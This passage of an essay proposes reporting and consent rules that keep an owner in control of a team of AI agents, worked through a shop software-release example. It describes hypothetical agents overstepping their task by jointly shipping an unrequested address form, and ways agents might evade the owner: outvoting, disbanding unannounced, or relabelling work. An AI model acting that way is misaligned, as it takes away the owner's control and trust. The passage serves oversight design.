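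3. News about the goal or a step is due within ten minutes, and before the agent starts other work. A proposal to act is due before the action, and the agent must wait for consent. The affected members can consent to changes within the authorized task. Only the principal can consent to anything beyond it.
4. Silence is not consent. The principal may list in advance certain reversible actions that an agent may take if nobody objects within a stated time.
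5. If serious harm is likely before anyone can answer, an agent may halt a process or restore an earlier state, provided the team can undo this. It must report at once and do nothing further without consent. An approaching deadline is not an emergency.
6. A report that something is finished or impossible must include evidence that the recipients can check.

The time limits fill the gap left by Theorems 3 and 4. The rule requires consent, rather than notice, when an agent takes initiative beyond its role, because an unread notice protects no one.

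Software can apply much of the first part without guessing at an agent's beliefs, by comparing each tool call with the record before the call runs. This works well for "install the new version", which the record assigns to the release agent, but badly for "check the correction", because many different actions could count as checking. For tasks like the second, the team still depends on the agent's judgement.

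### The rule in the shop

In the stalled release, the release agent would have reported at eleven o'clock that it was starting with a four-hour copy of the order records. At two o'clock, the testing agent would have read the entry and had no reason to suspect a crash.

Suppose the release agent had forgotten to report. The testing agent tries to install the new version, and the software holds the command back because the record assigns this step to someone else. The testing agent sends its proposal to the release agent and the owner. Neither answers, so the testing agent waits. At three o'clock the release agent finishes copying, reads the proposal and objects.

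If the release agent really had crashed, the owner could have reassigned the installation at any time before midnight on Friday. If the owner had been unreachable too, the shop would have missed its deadline and kept charging the wrong tax. The owner could reduce that risk by listing this takeover in advance, for example after five hours without a progress report, as long as the team can restore the old version.

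Under the same rule, if the coding agent finds that the tax is already right, it must say so within ten minutes and attach evidence, such as the receipt from a test purchase. The testing agent needs the release agent's agreement before running a shorter set of tests, because the release agent's step depends on them. It also needs the owner's agreement if the owner asked for the full set. The coding agent sends its idea for the address form to the owner and keeps working on the tax in the meantime. If the new version starts deleting orders, the testing agent may halt the installation and restore the old version.

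### When the whole team agrees to exceed its task

On Thursday, the coding agent shows the other two its new address form. All three agree that mistyped postcodes lead to the wrong tax. The testing agent writes extra tests, the release agent agrees to install the form along with the correction, and each agent records its consent. No agent hides anything from the others, and they have a mutual belief about exactly what they are doing. On Friday, the owner, who asked only for a tax correction, finds the new form on the live site.

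If the team consists of the three agents, they did not violate the original duty to inform, because the goal was still open and nobody had news to report. Joint intention doesn't rule out their action either, since they did together what they intended to do together, and even made a proper group decision. Better communication among them would only have made the agreement easier to reach.

Counting the owner as a member removes the secrecy, because mutual belief and any group decision about the form must then include the owner. But membership gives the owner only one vote in four. The agents can outvote the owner under majority rule, and if decisions must be unanimous, the owner can block the form but any agent can also block the owner. On Gilbert's view, the owner could not end the project without the agents' concurrence, and nobody should need the release agent's agreement to shut it down.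 Membership also adds work, because the owner would have to follow every discussion and tell the agents about every change of mind.

Treating the owner as an authority outside the team prevents the agents from outvoting the owner, since three agents that agree have no more authority than one. But joint-intention theory requires agents to inform only their teammates, so they could disband without telling the owner, who would keep waiting.

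The candidate rule therefore separates reporting to the owner from getting the owner's permission. The owner receives reports as a team member would, but also has the authority to limit what the agents do. Each agent has to report to the owner individually, and its teammates cannot release it from that duty.

The agents could still get around this, sometimes innocently. They might go ahead because they sincerely expect the owner to approve, though the Model Spec's passage on forecasts rules that out as a reason. Or they might record the form as part of "charge the right tax", so that it never appears as new work. To prevent that, the owner's authorization should list what the agents may change (for example, the tax calculation and its tests) as well as the purpose.

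Requiring three agents to report offers less protection than it seems to, because three copies of one model may all overlook the same limit. The owner needs at least one check that does not depend on them. For example, the live site could reject any version that changes files outside the owner's list. That would stop the address form even if no agent had mentioned it, and the agents would then have to report the rejected installation.

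### Too many reports

All of this takes up the owner's attention, and an owner who receives too many requests will probably stop reading them.

False alarms are the most serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues also used their mechanism, with a small model, to detect harmful runs in a set where about half were harmful. It caught 82% of them, and about a third of its alarms were false. Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary work. If only one run in a hundred were harmful, the same error rates would make about 98% of the alarms false.

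Sending reports only to those they affect saves a good deal of effort. In Nguyen and colleagues' teams of sixteen, the agents used on average about a third of the possible links between them. The owner can save more effort by approving limits once, as in the London example, instead of each action. The agents then need no further permission within those limits, and any request they do send is more likely to deserve attention. Minor news can go into a daily summary, or be sent only if it passes a threshold like STEAM's, but a takeover or an action beyond the authorized task always needs a report.

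Limits also need exceptions. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets. Clubic reports that the model should check before ordering a chocolate cake for that user, but should order cupcakes for a child's class without asking.

An owner may still tire of the reports and switch them off, as OpenAI's current guidance on side effects allows. But the owner should be able to waive only the reports sent to them, because the release agent still has to be told that somebody has changed the version it is about to install.
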